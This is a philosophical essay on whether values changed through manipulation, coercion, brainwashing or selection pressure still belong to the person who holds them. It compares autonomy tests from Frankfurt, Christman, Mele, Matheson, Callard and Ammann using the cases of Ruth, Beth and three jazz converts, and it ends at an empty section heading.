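# When Reflection Changes Our Values: Manipulation, Coercion and Selection Pressure as Grounds for Rejecting the Result

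## Why the way values change matters

People's values change over a lifetime, and societies' values change over centuries. Some of these changes come from thinking, and others come from threats, propaganda, habit and the company people keep. Philosophers of autonomy, who study what makes a person's choices and values her own, have long asked which of these causes should make someone distrust the values they produce. The same question comes up in metaethics, the study of what (if anything) makes claims about value true, and more recently in longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great weight in present decisions. Some longtermists want humanity to reflect on its values for a very long time before doing anything irreversible. People who reflected for that long might end up wanting things that would seem bizarre to anyone alive today, and someone would have to judge whether they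 had learned something or made a mistake.

Ann and Ruth are imaginary members of the Mormon Church in Utah in the 1890s. Both grew up believing that God approves of a man having several wives. Ann has lived in such a household for twenty years. She thinks about what she has seen there, talks to other wives, hears out the elders who defend the practice, and concludes that it is wrong. Ruth has never examined the question. But the federal government has been pressing the Church to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the Church's president announces a revelation against it. From then on, Ruth loses friends if she speaks well of polygamy. After keeping quiet for some years, she finds that she sincerely disapproves of it.

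The Mormon church gave up polygamy after pressure from the US government and a revelation reported by the church's president. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-run future, cites this as a case where outward conformity turned into real belief, because most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Ann and Ruth hold the same value with the same conviction, yet many people would feel that Ann's belongs to her in a way that Ruth's doesn't. Since the two women share the value, the complaint must be about how Ruth came to hold it. People can make this complaint without wanting Ruth to change back. Forethought also lists the countries that abolished slavery because Britain pressured them, and the turn to democracy in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Few people would want to reverse those changes. A value can be good even if the process that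 produced it was bad. A *disqualifier* is a feature of a process that removes or weakens the authority of the resulting values, whatever they are. An *imposed value* is one whose origin contains a disqualifier, so that it does not count as the holder's own.

### Correcting a mistake and changing an aim

People often change their minds without changing their values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gave a simple example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. A friend who knows it is in box B won't simply hand him box A, because what Fred wants is the diamond. Once Fred learns the truth, he will ask for box B, but his values will be the same. He was mistaken about how to get the diamond, and his choice counts as a mistake because he wanted the diamond all along.

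Ann's change goes deeper because what she learned altered what she wants for its own sake. Her change could also be described as seeing what fair treatment for wives required, when she had wanted it all along, and sometimes that kind of description is right. But nearly any change of heart, including Ruth's, can be described that way, so the description can't distinguish the two women. A *reflective value change* is a change in what someone values for its own sake that happens while they think, learn or deliberate.

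The line between means and ends is not always this clear. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) mentions a man who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. Perhaps he is mistaken about means, if he wanted pleasant tastes all along. Sobel prefers to say that an attitude based on a false idea of a thing is not fully an attitude toward that thing, so tasting the pineapple acquaints the man with what he was judging.

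In another, messier story from Yudkowsky, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified at his plan if his hatred cooled. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred doesn't really want to kill Steve. That seems right, but reaching this conclusion requires deciding that Fred's principle may overrule his hatred, even though both are his. The diamond story required no such decision.

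### What a better-informed self would want

These examples suggest a general theory of value. According to *idealizing subjectivism*, a thing X is valuable for a person A if and only if, and because, A would value X after an *idealization procedure*. This is a real or imagined process that leads from A's present values to the ones A would hold with better knowledge, reasoning or conditions for thought. Those later values are A's *idealized values*. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed to settle which of two things is better for a person by asking which she prefers once she is fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick asked what people would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Many twentieth-century philosophers, including John Rawls and Peter Railton, developed their own versions.

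The words "and because" distinguish idealizing subjectivism from moral realism. A moral realist, who thinks that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them, can agree that a well-informed A would value X, but would say that A was noticing a value that was already there. The idealizing subjectivist thinks A's attitude is what gives X its value. Much of the theory's appeal is that it allows people to be wrong about what they should want without adding any special facts about value to the universe.

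On this theory, A's real values are whatever the procedure produces, so everything depends on the procedure. A blow on the head also leads from present values to new ones. We can't rule it out by requiring that a procedure leave A's real values intact, because the procedure's result defines those values. An observer also can't look up A's goals before and after, because people have a tangle of wants, habits and half-worked-out principles rather than goals written down in some compartment of the brain. As Yudkowsky jokingly pointed out, Fred would have grounds to object to a process that replaced him with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves, even if someone called it volition-extrapolation.

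Yudkowsky's own proposal was a collective version of the theory, *coherent extrapolated volition*, as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The machine would work out what human beings would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, and it would act on the wishes that many people's extrapolations share. Yudkowsky included the clause about growing up together because he did not want to know what each person would conclude in isolation. But an extrapolation that includes other people also includes their influence, good and bad, and someone has to decide which is which. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and allowed that some of the ways ideas spread might not be worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

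The *long reflection* is a different kind of proposal because actual people would carry it out. The philosopher William MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, which MichaelA (2020) quotes at length in *Quotes about the long reflection*. MacAskill argues that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, thought slavery justified because some people's good life depended on it, and that people today are probably making mistakes as bad without knowing it. He therefore proposes that humanity first bring the risk of its own extinction close to zero, then spend a long period (perhaps tens of thousands of years) working out what is of value before it settles the stars or commits itself to any one kind of civilization. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) places the long reflection between two other phases, "Reaching Existential Security" and "Achieving Our Potential" (quoted in *What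 is existential security*). MacAskill has since become less attached to the plan. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats it as one candidate among others for a "viatopia", his word for any state of society on track for a near-best future.

### Galaxy Joe

Nearly every version of idealization requires something like full information, which is more than any human brain could hold. Philosophers tend to write as if an ordinary person could have it after a good education and some time to think. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher with some sympathy for idealizing subjectivism, took the requirement literally and imagined an enhanced descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he called "galaxy Joe".

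Galaxy Joe shows the present Joe his ideal world, where enormously complicated patterns of light bounce around among microscopic mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something for which the present Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and tries comparing it to abstract jazz. He thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Suppose the present Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He leans towards the puppies, whose appeal he can at least see. Galaxy Joe gravely tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. By stipulation, the present Joe would agree if he went through the enhancement himself.

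Galaxy Joe knows far more than Joe and is sure of his values, but his certainty can't show that the process that changed them was sound, because that process also produced the certainty. Suppose someone brainwashes Joe into caring only about paperclips. The new Joe would strongly approve of the brainwashing, because it led him to make paperclips and he thinks paperclips are what matters. A skilled brainwasher could even make him remember it as the day he realized this.

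Joe's approval is evidence that the process was sound only to the extent that approval is more likely after a sound process than after an unsound one. If brainwashing produces approval about as reliably as insight does, Joe's approval should barely change anyone's opinion of the process. Regret is more informative, because someone who wishes she had never gone through a process gives others a reason to suspect it. But Ruth has no regrets. She is glad she stopped believing in plural marriage, and so is Ann. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) examines the everyday form of this inference, in which a person takes the gladness she expects to feel later as a reason to act now.

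The trouble gets worse if people also use their idealized selves to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky hoped that his starting definition could be rough, because humanity's extrapolated wishes would then improve it. But he admitted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final definitions, each acceptable by its own standards. The present Joe could try to choose the procedure instead, and in practice he may have to. But he may be conflicted about which to choose, and he can be wrong about procedures too. Some people would gladly pick one that fixes their opinions early and shuts out later evidence.

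The strangeness of galaxy Joe's world is a poor guide to whether he has gone wrong. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest would not understand, but privacy would be just as important. Values can also change in the course of a normal life. *Choosing for changing selves I* uses the philosopher L. A. Paul's term "personally transformative experiences" for the experiences that change them. If a value counted only when it made sense to the earlier self, much of the moral progress since Aristotle would not count, because it would not have made sense to him.

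Strangeness isn't even a reliable sign of tampering. Ruth's new value is easy to understand, and half the country already held it. Yudkowsky used the word "distance" both for how hard a future value would be to explain to the present self and for how firm the steps leading to it are. But someone may reach an incomprehensible value through a long chain of sound steps, or a familiar one through a single unsound step.

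When the values that reflection produces seem strange, the present self can't check the steps that led to them, which is a reason for caution about acting on them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can grasp. Yudkowsky thought this a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. That seems a sensible policy for people who can't tell whether their remote selves are wise or deranged, though it doesn't help them find out.

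For that they need to know how the remote selves got there. Carlsmith brings this out by changing the starting point. One could presumably enhance a dog, step by step, into a being with a galaxy-sized brain, and nobody deciding whether to put down old Fido would think of asking it. Descent from Fido plus vast knowledge doesn't give the creature authority over what is good for Fido. If galaxy Joe has authority over Joe, something about the route from one to the other must supply it, and something else about a route could take it away. The main candidates for taking it away are these:

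- Manipulation, or influence that works through a fault it causes or exploits in someone's thinking or feeling (philosophers dispute the exact definition).
- Coercion, which gets people to comply by threats or force that leave them no acceptable alternative.
- Indoctrination, meaning teaching that leaves people unable or unwilling to weigh reasons against what they learned.
- Unequal power over the process, as when a few people decide what everyone else gets to hear or whose conclusions count.
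- Selection pressure, under which some values become more common because they, or the people who hold them, spread, survive or gain resources faster. It is *memetic* when ideas win out by being easier to pass from mind to mind.

Unlike manipulation and coercion, selection pressure can change values without anyone intending it. Forethought still counts it among the obstacles to a good future, since evolutionary forces may do more than anyone's deliberation to explain how things turn out. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, similarly distinguishes two kinds of danger to a long reflection: distortions that arise within the process and attempts by outsiders to hijack it.

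### What realists can check and anti-realists can't

How anyone could defend such a list depends on metaethics. The philosopher David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out in order to attack it, uses the example of a watch. Charging the battery and cleaning the mechanism make sense because there is a correct time, and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, any reading would be right and maintenance would be pointless. Enoch thinks idealizing subjectivists are in this position, because they want to improve the instrument while denying that there is anything for it to measure.

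A realist does not have this difficulty explaining what is wrong with how Ruth changed her mind. Federal pressure and the fear of losing friends would have changed it whether or not polygamy was wrong, whereas Ann was attending to how the wives around her fared, which is plausibly relevant to whether polygamy is wrong. For the realist, disqualifiers are influences that make reflection less reliable as a way of finding the moral truth. Ruth may still be right, but by coincidence. The realist can also use agreement as a check. In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill said he hoped that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and that if they didn't, he would become more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter.

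Still, the realist's advantage is smaller than the watch comparison implies. The owner of a doubtful watch can check it against a clock, but nobody has a second source of moral truth against which to check the conclusions of a long reflection. A conclusion's oddness doesn't show that it is wrong either, because Forethought argues that if realism is true, the correct view would probably seem alien to most people. The realist knows what question to ask about a process but has to answer it indirectly.

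Anti-realists deny that there are mind-independent facts about value, so they can't ask whether a process tracks them. Sobel offers a partial substitute. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the organisers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They don't need to know which flavour ought to win, because the aim is to let her know what each one is really like. In Sobel's view, idealization does the same for ways of living. It reveals facts about the options, which anti-realists also believe in. Enoch was not persuaded, and the exchange continued in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

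Sobel's standard rules out lies and any other influence that works by giving people a false picture of what they are choosing. But Ruth may have no false beliefs about what plural marriage is like. Perfect acquaintance with the options may also be impossible, as Sobel himself had argued in earlier work. A person can't sample each of her possible first kisses as a first kiss, because after one of them the others would no longer be first. The order of experiences makes a difference, and an accurate picture of every option doesn't determine which order is right.

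The anti-realist also can't rely on people agreeing after they reflect. Forethought points out that people who make no factual or logical errors still have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions against the simplicity of a theory, and how far from their starting point they are willing to go. Different decisions will lead them to different values. If they start with the same values and change them only a little, they will still be close together, but if they change them a lot, they may not be. A realist would conclude that at least one of two groups who end up far apart has made a mistake, whereas an anti-realist could say that they may be far apart just because their values have changed so much.

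Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are at most advisers, and that people have to choose for themselves which ones to heed, with no further fact to settle the choice. If he is right, a list of disqualifiers records which influences people refuse to defer to, and an anti-realist would have to defend it by appeal to what people already care about. Ruth, for instance, could ask whether, by her own standards, some years of keeping quiet were a good way to find out what to think about marriage. But those years also helped form the standards she would be using.

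## Tests for whether a changed value is one's own

Ruth could start by asking whether she is happy to disapprove of polygamy. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will around this kind of question. He pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict's craving for heroin is a *first-order* desire, and his wish to be rid of the craving, or to keep it, is a *second-order* one. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to stay clean, while a willing addict is content to act on his craving. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict *identifies* with his craving, which makes it his own even if he could never resist it.

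Ruth's new value counts as her own under this test because she is glad to have it. The same is true of nearly any value that other people have instilled thoroughly enough. John Christman's *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988) describes a woman whose upbringing leads her to see being a subservient housewife as her true calling. She wants to serve and wants to have that desire, but the same conditioning produced both desires. Christman also discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who hates doing the dishes but makes herself do them out of a sense of duty that other people conditioned into her. Frankfurt's theory seems to imply that the sense of duty belongs to her true self, but it is at least as plausible that the hatred of doing the dishes does.

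Gerald Dworkin kept Frankfurt's idea and added a requirement he called *procedural independence*. The person must identify with her desires, and nothing may have influenced her in ways that make this identification "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin wrote that applying this requirement means distinguishing influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from those that improve them. Hypnosis is easy to classify, but Ruth's fear of losing her friends isn't, and Dworkin's formula is too general to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) objects more generally that merely stipulating that some influences pervert a person's thinking doesn't explain why those influences do so and others don't.

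### Would she have resisted?

In 1991 Christman proposed to let the person's own reaction to the process decide. Alfred Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the test in full. A desire is a person's own if three things are true:

- She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance did not come about (or would not have) under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
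- Her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

So the test is how Ruth would have reacted if she had noticed what was happening to her, even if she never did. But her reaction would probably have depended on when she noticed. If someone had shown her in 1891 what years of keeping quiet would do to her opinions, she would probably have resisted, because she still believed in plural marriage. By 1899 she probably wouldn't have minded. Christman's conditions don't settle which of these reactions counts. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) admitted a related weakness, that all sorts of irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have done in an imaginary situation.

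He later changed the test. In the version he published in 2007, a value is a person's own only if she would not feel alienated from it after thinking critically and at length about it in light of how she came to have it. This fixes the date, since her present self does the reflecting. It also makes it much easier for a skilled brainwasher to implant a value that passes the test.

### Ann and Beth

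Mele showed why in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), with a story about two philosophers, Ann (not the one in Utah) and Beth. Ann works at philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that many other things in life matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he has psychologists find out what makes Ann so productive, then hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth Ann's ranking of values and erase whatever competes with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and, like Ann, approves of her priorities when she reflects on them.

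Ann and Beth are "psychological twins" in every respect that seems relevant. If ownership depended only on a person's present psychology, both or neither would own their devotion to philosophy. Most people want to say that only Ann does, and the only difference left to explain this is how each woman acquired her devotion. In *Beyond History*, Steven Weimer (2009) accepts this argument because he can't find any internal difference that must exist between a victim of mind control and someone with an ordinary past. He also doubts that Christman's revised test can handle such twins, because Beth's reaction to her history will come from the mind the brainwashers gave her. She might be furious with the dean and still be delighted with the result.

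On Mele's own test, a person is *compelled* to have a value, so that it isn't authentically hers, if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and if the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. These capacities, which may be fairly modest, include assessing and revising one's values rationally, and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. A person is practically unable to shed a value when her psychological make-up prevents her from voluntarily bringing about the conditions that would let her shed it, and those conditions won't arise in any other way.

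The bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it herself, or if she has or once had other values that would support identifying with the new one. Those other values don't qualify if they are unsheddable products of bypassing she didn't ask for.

Beth's devotion to philosophy fails both parts of this test. Mele presumably requires both because if she could have dropped the devotion as soon as she disliked it, keeping it would have been partly her own doing. He treats failing the test only as a sufficient condition for compulsion, so a value can pass and still not be someone's own for some other reason.

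### The structuralist reply

*Structuralists* think that ownership depends on how a person's mind fits together now. Frankfurt accepted what this implies about Beth. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as holding that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that is well integrated with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his responsibility is concerned. David Shoemaker instead suggests that a manipulated person can't reflect critically on the values that others have implanted. Weimer answers that the brainwashers can leave her powers of reflection intact and make the new values so central that she uses them to judge everything else, which is how most people's deepest values work.

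Benjamin Matheson's *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility* (2018) gives the most developed reply. He proposes that a person owns a mental state if and only if it is part of, or partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states. To explain coherence, he imagines an ideal narrator who knows everything in the person's mind and tries to tell an intelligible story about why she acted as she did, using her memories, cares and plans. For example, a stage hypnotist implants in a man called Larry the few desires needed to make him rob a bank. The narrator can say that Larry wanted to rob the bank and wanted to have that desire, but nothing else in Larry's mind fits the story. Matheson therefore concludes, without looking at Larry's past, that Larry doesn't own the desire.

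Beth is a harder case because the brainwashers changed so much more. Matheson discusses one of Mele's later stories, in which a very kind woman wakes up with the values of a serial killer and murders her neighbour. All her memories are still those of a kind person, so the narrator's story is incoherent and the values aren't hers. But if the brainwashers also give her false memories that match her new values, Matheson sees no good reason to deny that she is responsible for the murder. He adds that, on a psychological view of personal identity, she is no longer the woman who went to bed.

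This has the odd result that a brainwasher can give his victim a better claim to her new values by tampering with more of her mind. Beth the philosopher may not even need the false memories, because people sometimes turn from a balanced life to an obsessive one, and a good narrator could probably make sense of the change. Still, Matheson's point about identity narrows the dispute. If the woman who wakes up is someone else, her values are no guide to what the original Beth ought to want. The structuralist and the historian disagree about whether the new woman owns her values, but they can agree that the old Beth has no reason to defer to those values. The question of deference is the one that matters for galaxy Joe.

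### Aiming at a value one doesn't have yet

Mele's test favours changes that go through a person's own capacities for control, but it is hard to see how those capacities could produce a really new value. Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. Suppose a woman comes to value exercise because she already values health. She has only worked out what her old values require, so nothing fundamental about her is new. If she instead comes to value something with no rational connection to her old values, that value is new, but it looks like an accident or something other people did to her, and not a value she gave herself.

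Callard answers that people can partly grasp a value. Someone who signs up for a course in classical music may suspect that the music has something in it that she can't hear yet. She doesn't love the music yet, but she has what Callard calls a *proleptic reason* to take the course, one that she can only partly appreciate now and will fully understand only if she becomes the person she is trying to be. Callard calls this process of coming to hold a value *aspiration*. Until it is over, the aspirant can't be certain that she wants the value she is working towards.

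Strawson's dilemma assumes that the earlier self's values must justify the later self's if the two are to be rationally connected. Callard reverses the direction of justification, arguing that an aspirant judges her present efforts by the standards of the person she hopes to become. A beginner does this when she keeps practising a phrase until it sounds right, without yet knowing exactly what "right" is.

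This helps Joe because it explains how he could reasonably set out towards values he doesn't understand. But it is also dangerous because it lends authority to his later self, whose authority is in doubt. A new recruit to a cult may also have an inkling of something wonderful, and a few years later she may report that she has found it. Callard can reply that aspiration has to be the person's own work, whatever she says at the end. Callard compares a good mentor to someone helping a child to ride a bicycle, who bears less of the weight as the child learns to balance. A cult usually wants its members to remain dependent on it.

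### Four changes of heart

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that people's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how those values change. She illustrates the difference with three people who come to love jazz.

Daniel finds jazz so boring that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects that his jazz-loving friend is right to value it. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make all its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows next, starts showing videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about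 it.

Ammann asks how far each person determined the process, and how far they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen to go to her first meeting, but the cult's methods then took away most of her control. Finley falls between them. The company's interest in keeping people watching shaped the recommendations, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing, but nobody drugged Finley. Ammann offers the test as a starting point and doesn't think it covers everything.

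The table below applies the tests to these three and to Beth the philosopher. Some results depend on details the stories leave out. I assume that all four are now happy with their new values, that Elsa and Beth can't shed theirs, and that Finley could.

| Test | Daniel | Elsa | Finley | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does the person want to have the value? | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
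| Dworkin: did the influences leave critical faculties intact? | Passes | Fails | Unclear | Fails |
| Christman in 1991: would the person have let it happen, thinking clearly? | Passes | Fails | Probably passes | Fails |
| Christman in 2007: would the person accept the value now, knowing its history? | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Mele: did the change avoid bypassing control, or leave the value sheddable? | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
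| Matheson: does the value fit the rest of the person's mind? | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Unclear |
| Ammann: could the person steer or stop the change? | Passes | Fails | Partly passes | Fails |

Daniel passes every test. For Elsa and Beth, tests that look at how the change happened give different results from those that look at how the person feels about it now. Elsa is, if anything, the harder case for a structuralist, because her years in the cult have given her real memories of learning to love jazz among friends, and a narrator could tell a good story about her.

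The historical tests give different results for Finley. A video about jazz mostly acquaints people with jazz, so it is hard to see what it bypasses. Ammann counts it against Finley's case that Finley was passive at the start and did not foresee what would follow, but this seems too demanding. If a lack of initiative made a value suspect, people would have to distrust their love of any music they discovered because a neighbour played it through the wall. Callard gives the similar example of someone who happens to end up in Osaka, surrounded by superb food. The accident may spark an interest, but turning it into a passion takes years of the person's own effort. By the time Finley is buying books, a similar effort may be under way. Whether Finley could have stopped, which is the other half of Ammann's test, seems more important than who began the process.

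### Is this the genetic fallacy?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is usually a mistake. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but benzene is still a ring. Someone could object that the historical tests involve the same mistake about values, because if jazz is worth loving, it shouldn't matter that Elsa learned to love it in a cult.

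It doesn't matter to whether jazz is worth loving. Daniel and Elsa love the same music, and nobody who calls Elsa's love imposed has to think any less of jazz. The tests concern whether her love is hers. That is no side issue for an idealizing subjectivist, whose theory makes everything depend on the process. A moral realist should care about origins too. Chemists could test Kekulé's idea in the laboratory, but nobody can test a value that way, so its origin is a larger part of the evidence. (Arguments that evolution undermines moral beliefs work in this way.)

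The objection is stronger against Christman's original test. As he conceded in his reply to Mele, a woman might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the crotchety old teacher who taught her. Had she attended to those methods at the time, she might well have resisted, in which case the original test implies that her love of the piano isn't her own. That seems wrong, and the revised test avoids it, since she can learn everything about her lessons and still embrace the piano. But the revised test does this by making her present attitudes decisive, and Beth passes it for the same reason.

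Mele's test can separate the pianist's case from Beth's. The old teacher made the pianist miserable, but he didn't bypass her ability to judge whether playing was worth the misery, and she could presumably have given it up as an adult. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's judgement and left her unable to give up her new values. It is less clear how much judgement a small child has to bypass. The origins of a value therefore matter, but a person's dislike of them is a poor guide to which ones matter.

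A value with a bad origin can also become a person's own later. Suppose that Elsa leaves the cult, recovers her ability to think for herself, and finds that she could easily stop listening to jazz but doesn't want to. The original process was still bad, but she now keeps the value by choice, and after ten years of enjoying jazz it would be strange to tell her that she doesn't really like it. Mele's test would no longer count against the value.

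### Standards with a history of their own

When Elsa reconsiders jazz, she has to use her other values, and those came from somewhere too. This is a problem for every test so far. Irving Thalberg raised it against Dworkin in 1978. If someone owns a desire only because she identifies with it, and her identifying must also be free of alien influence, then it seems she must identify with her identifying, and so on without end. If the series just stops, nothing shows that the last attitude is her own. Frankfurt replied in 1987 that it can stop at a *decisive* endorsement, which a person makes believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Christman answers that a hypnotist could implant such an endorsement, along with an instruction to stand by it even if the person learns about the hypnosis.

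Looking at history still leaves a regress, which now runs backwards in time. Whether Beth would have resisted the brainwashers depends on her earlier values, which depended on still earlier ones, and eventually on what her parents taught her. If each self gets its authority from the one before, the search ends in infancy, where, as Callard says, "we run out of self altogether".

Mele responds with a weaker test, which requires only that a value not have a certain kind of bad history. He imagines Athena, a woman who magically comes into existence as an adult, with beliefs, values and a strong ability to shed any value she has. Mele isn't sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees no obstacle to her values being her own, even though she has no past.

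His 2025 paper defends a similar negative condition for moral responsibility. Suppose a person's long-standing values, for which she was responsible, ruled out even wanting to do a certain thing, and manipulators then suddenly reversed those values without her consent. The condition excuses her for doing it if the new values make her unable to do otherwise, or if any remaining ability to do otherwise depends only on values the manipulators supplied. It does not require her earlier values to have passed a test of their own.

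Real children are more useful here than Athena. Unless nobody is ever responsible for anything, some child must do something responsibly while acting from a character she wasn't responsible for. It is therefore too strong to demand that a person's values always trace back to earlier values of her own. Michael McKenna concludes that it is "just dumb luck" which values children start with, and that how they acquired them doesn't matter to their first responsible acts. Mele disagrees. If manipulators gave a nice little boy the values of a little rascal overnight, and the next morning he was gleefully unkind to a playmate, it would seem unfair to blame him. Before the manipulation he had learned a little from the consequences of what he did and adjusted his behaviour, so his old values were to a small extent his own doing. This suggests that people can come to own their values gradually, without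 a first moment at which they choose them from nothing.

Judging one's own values is still circular, because people have to use some of them to judge others. Philosophers often compare this to Otto Neurath's image of a ship that its crew must rebuild at sea. The crew can replace any plank while standing on the rest, but they can't take the whole ship apart at once. Callard points out that the ship may end up looking nothing like the original, as long as the sailors on board do the work. Daniel changed his own values in this way, whereas Beth's brainwashers changed hers without her knowledge, along with the judgment she would have used to assess the new ones.

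If this is right, a test can show at most that a *change* was someone's own, given the values she had when it began. That is enough to condemn what the dean did to Beth. It is less useful in Ruth's case, because she first believed in plural marriage because her family and church taught her to. If she would have resisted losing that belief, the change went against her earlier values, but the test can't show whether those values were her own.

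Some philosophers, including Derk Pereboom, would say that cases of mind control only draw attention to a situation everyone is in. If events outside people's control determine all their motives, then Daniel governs himself no more than Elsa does. But even someone who believes this can see that Daniel was free to walk out of the concert hall, which gives them a reason to prefer his kind of change.

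### Partial ownership and irreversible choices

It is natural to say that Finley's love of jazz is mostly Finley's own, and a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder allows for this. They think people are more responsible for actions that come from deeper beliefs and desires, and less responsible when other deep beliefs and desires oppose them. Matheson rejects the claim that opposition reduces responsibility, because someone torn between giving money to charity and keeping it can be responsible for doing either. Inner conflict alone is poor evidence of outside interference, and may even be a sign that the person is thinking.

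The features used in the historical tests also come in degrees. Influences can bypass more or less of someone's judgement, and values can be easier or harder to shed. These needn't go together, so there may be no single scale of ownership. They can differ sharply, as in Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful reflection, makes herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she realized and judges that she should get rid of the craving at once, but she can't. Nothing bypassed her judgement when she acquired the craving, yet it seems plain that she no longer governs it.

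In 1993 Mele concluded that a person has a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge that it would be best to. Weimer thinks this condition is too weak. He imagines another addict, who has the willpower to quit if she ever decided to, but whose addiction prevents her from thinking clearly about whether she should. She never rationally judges that it would be best to shed her desire, so she satisfies Mele's condition, though she is just as stuck as Alice. Weimer therefore adds a requirement, adapted from Richard Arneson, that the person be disposed and able to review the desire rationally when new evidence calls for it.

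He doesn't require her to be able to drop any value at will. Martin Luther is supposed to have said of his reforming convictions that he could do no other, and this hardly shows that they weren't his. But suppose someone had given Luther reliable evidence before his hearing that the biblical passages he relied on were a translator's forgery. If he had been unable even to take this in, people would start to wonder whether he had control over his convictions.

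Alice probably gave valid consent to a change she could never reverse, since she knew a great deal about addiction and nobody wronged her. But her consent covered the start of the craving, and it doesn't make the craving hers after she has changed her mind. Mele's exception for bypassing that people arrange themselves has a similar limit. If Beth had hired the brainwashers, she would have had no complaint against them, and his test would not count her new values as compelled, but we could still reasonably ask how well she understood what she was buying. Daniel didn't know what loving jazz would be like either, but he found out gradually and could have stopped if he disliked what he found, whereas Beth would have had to decide everything in advance.

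Ammann's test is stricter about this. It would be illegitimate, by her standard, to press a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. That may rule out too much. Some worthwhile changes are dangerous to stop partway through, and people who have children make a change that they can't undo and can't fully imagine. Most parents can still notice if something has gone wrong, however, and say so.

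A drug that produced lifelong devotion to a cause and removed the ability to doubt it would be different. A woman might take it freely after thinking hard about the cause, but the only support for her devotion would then be what she knew before she took it, and her approval twenty years later would count for no more than the brainwashed Joe's.

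## Manipulation and the line between insight and mind-hacking

The dean's brainwashers replaced most of what Beth cared about at once, using methods that nobody actually has. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), calls this *global* manipulation, as distinct from ordinary tactics such as flattery, nagging, guilt trips and making people doubt their own judgement. Ordinary manipulation rarely changes anyone's values overnight, but most people encounter it often, and years of it could change what someone cares about. It is also harder to tell apart from honest influence, because manipulators and honest friends both use words and appeal to feelings.

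Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, retells Anne Barnhill's story of Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike's pressure can be compared with two other kinds of influence. A health department frightens smokers by printing photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, without telling them anything new. An employer enrols all staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, knowing that many people never get round to filling in the form. Most people would probably call Mike manipulative and the photographs fair, but they would disagree about the pension.

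### What makes influence manipulative

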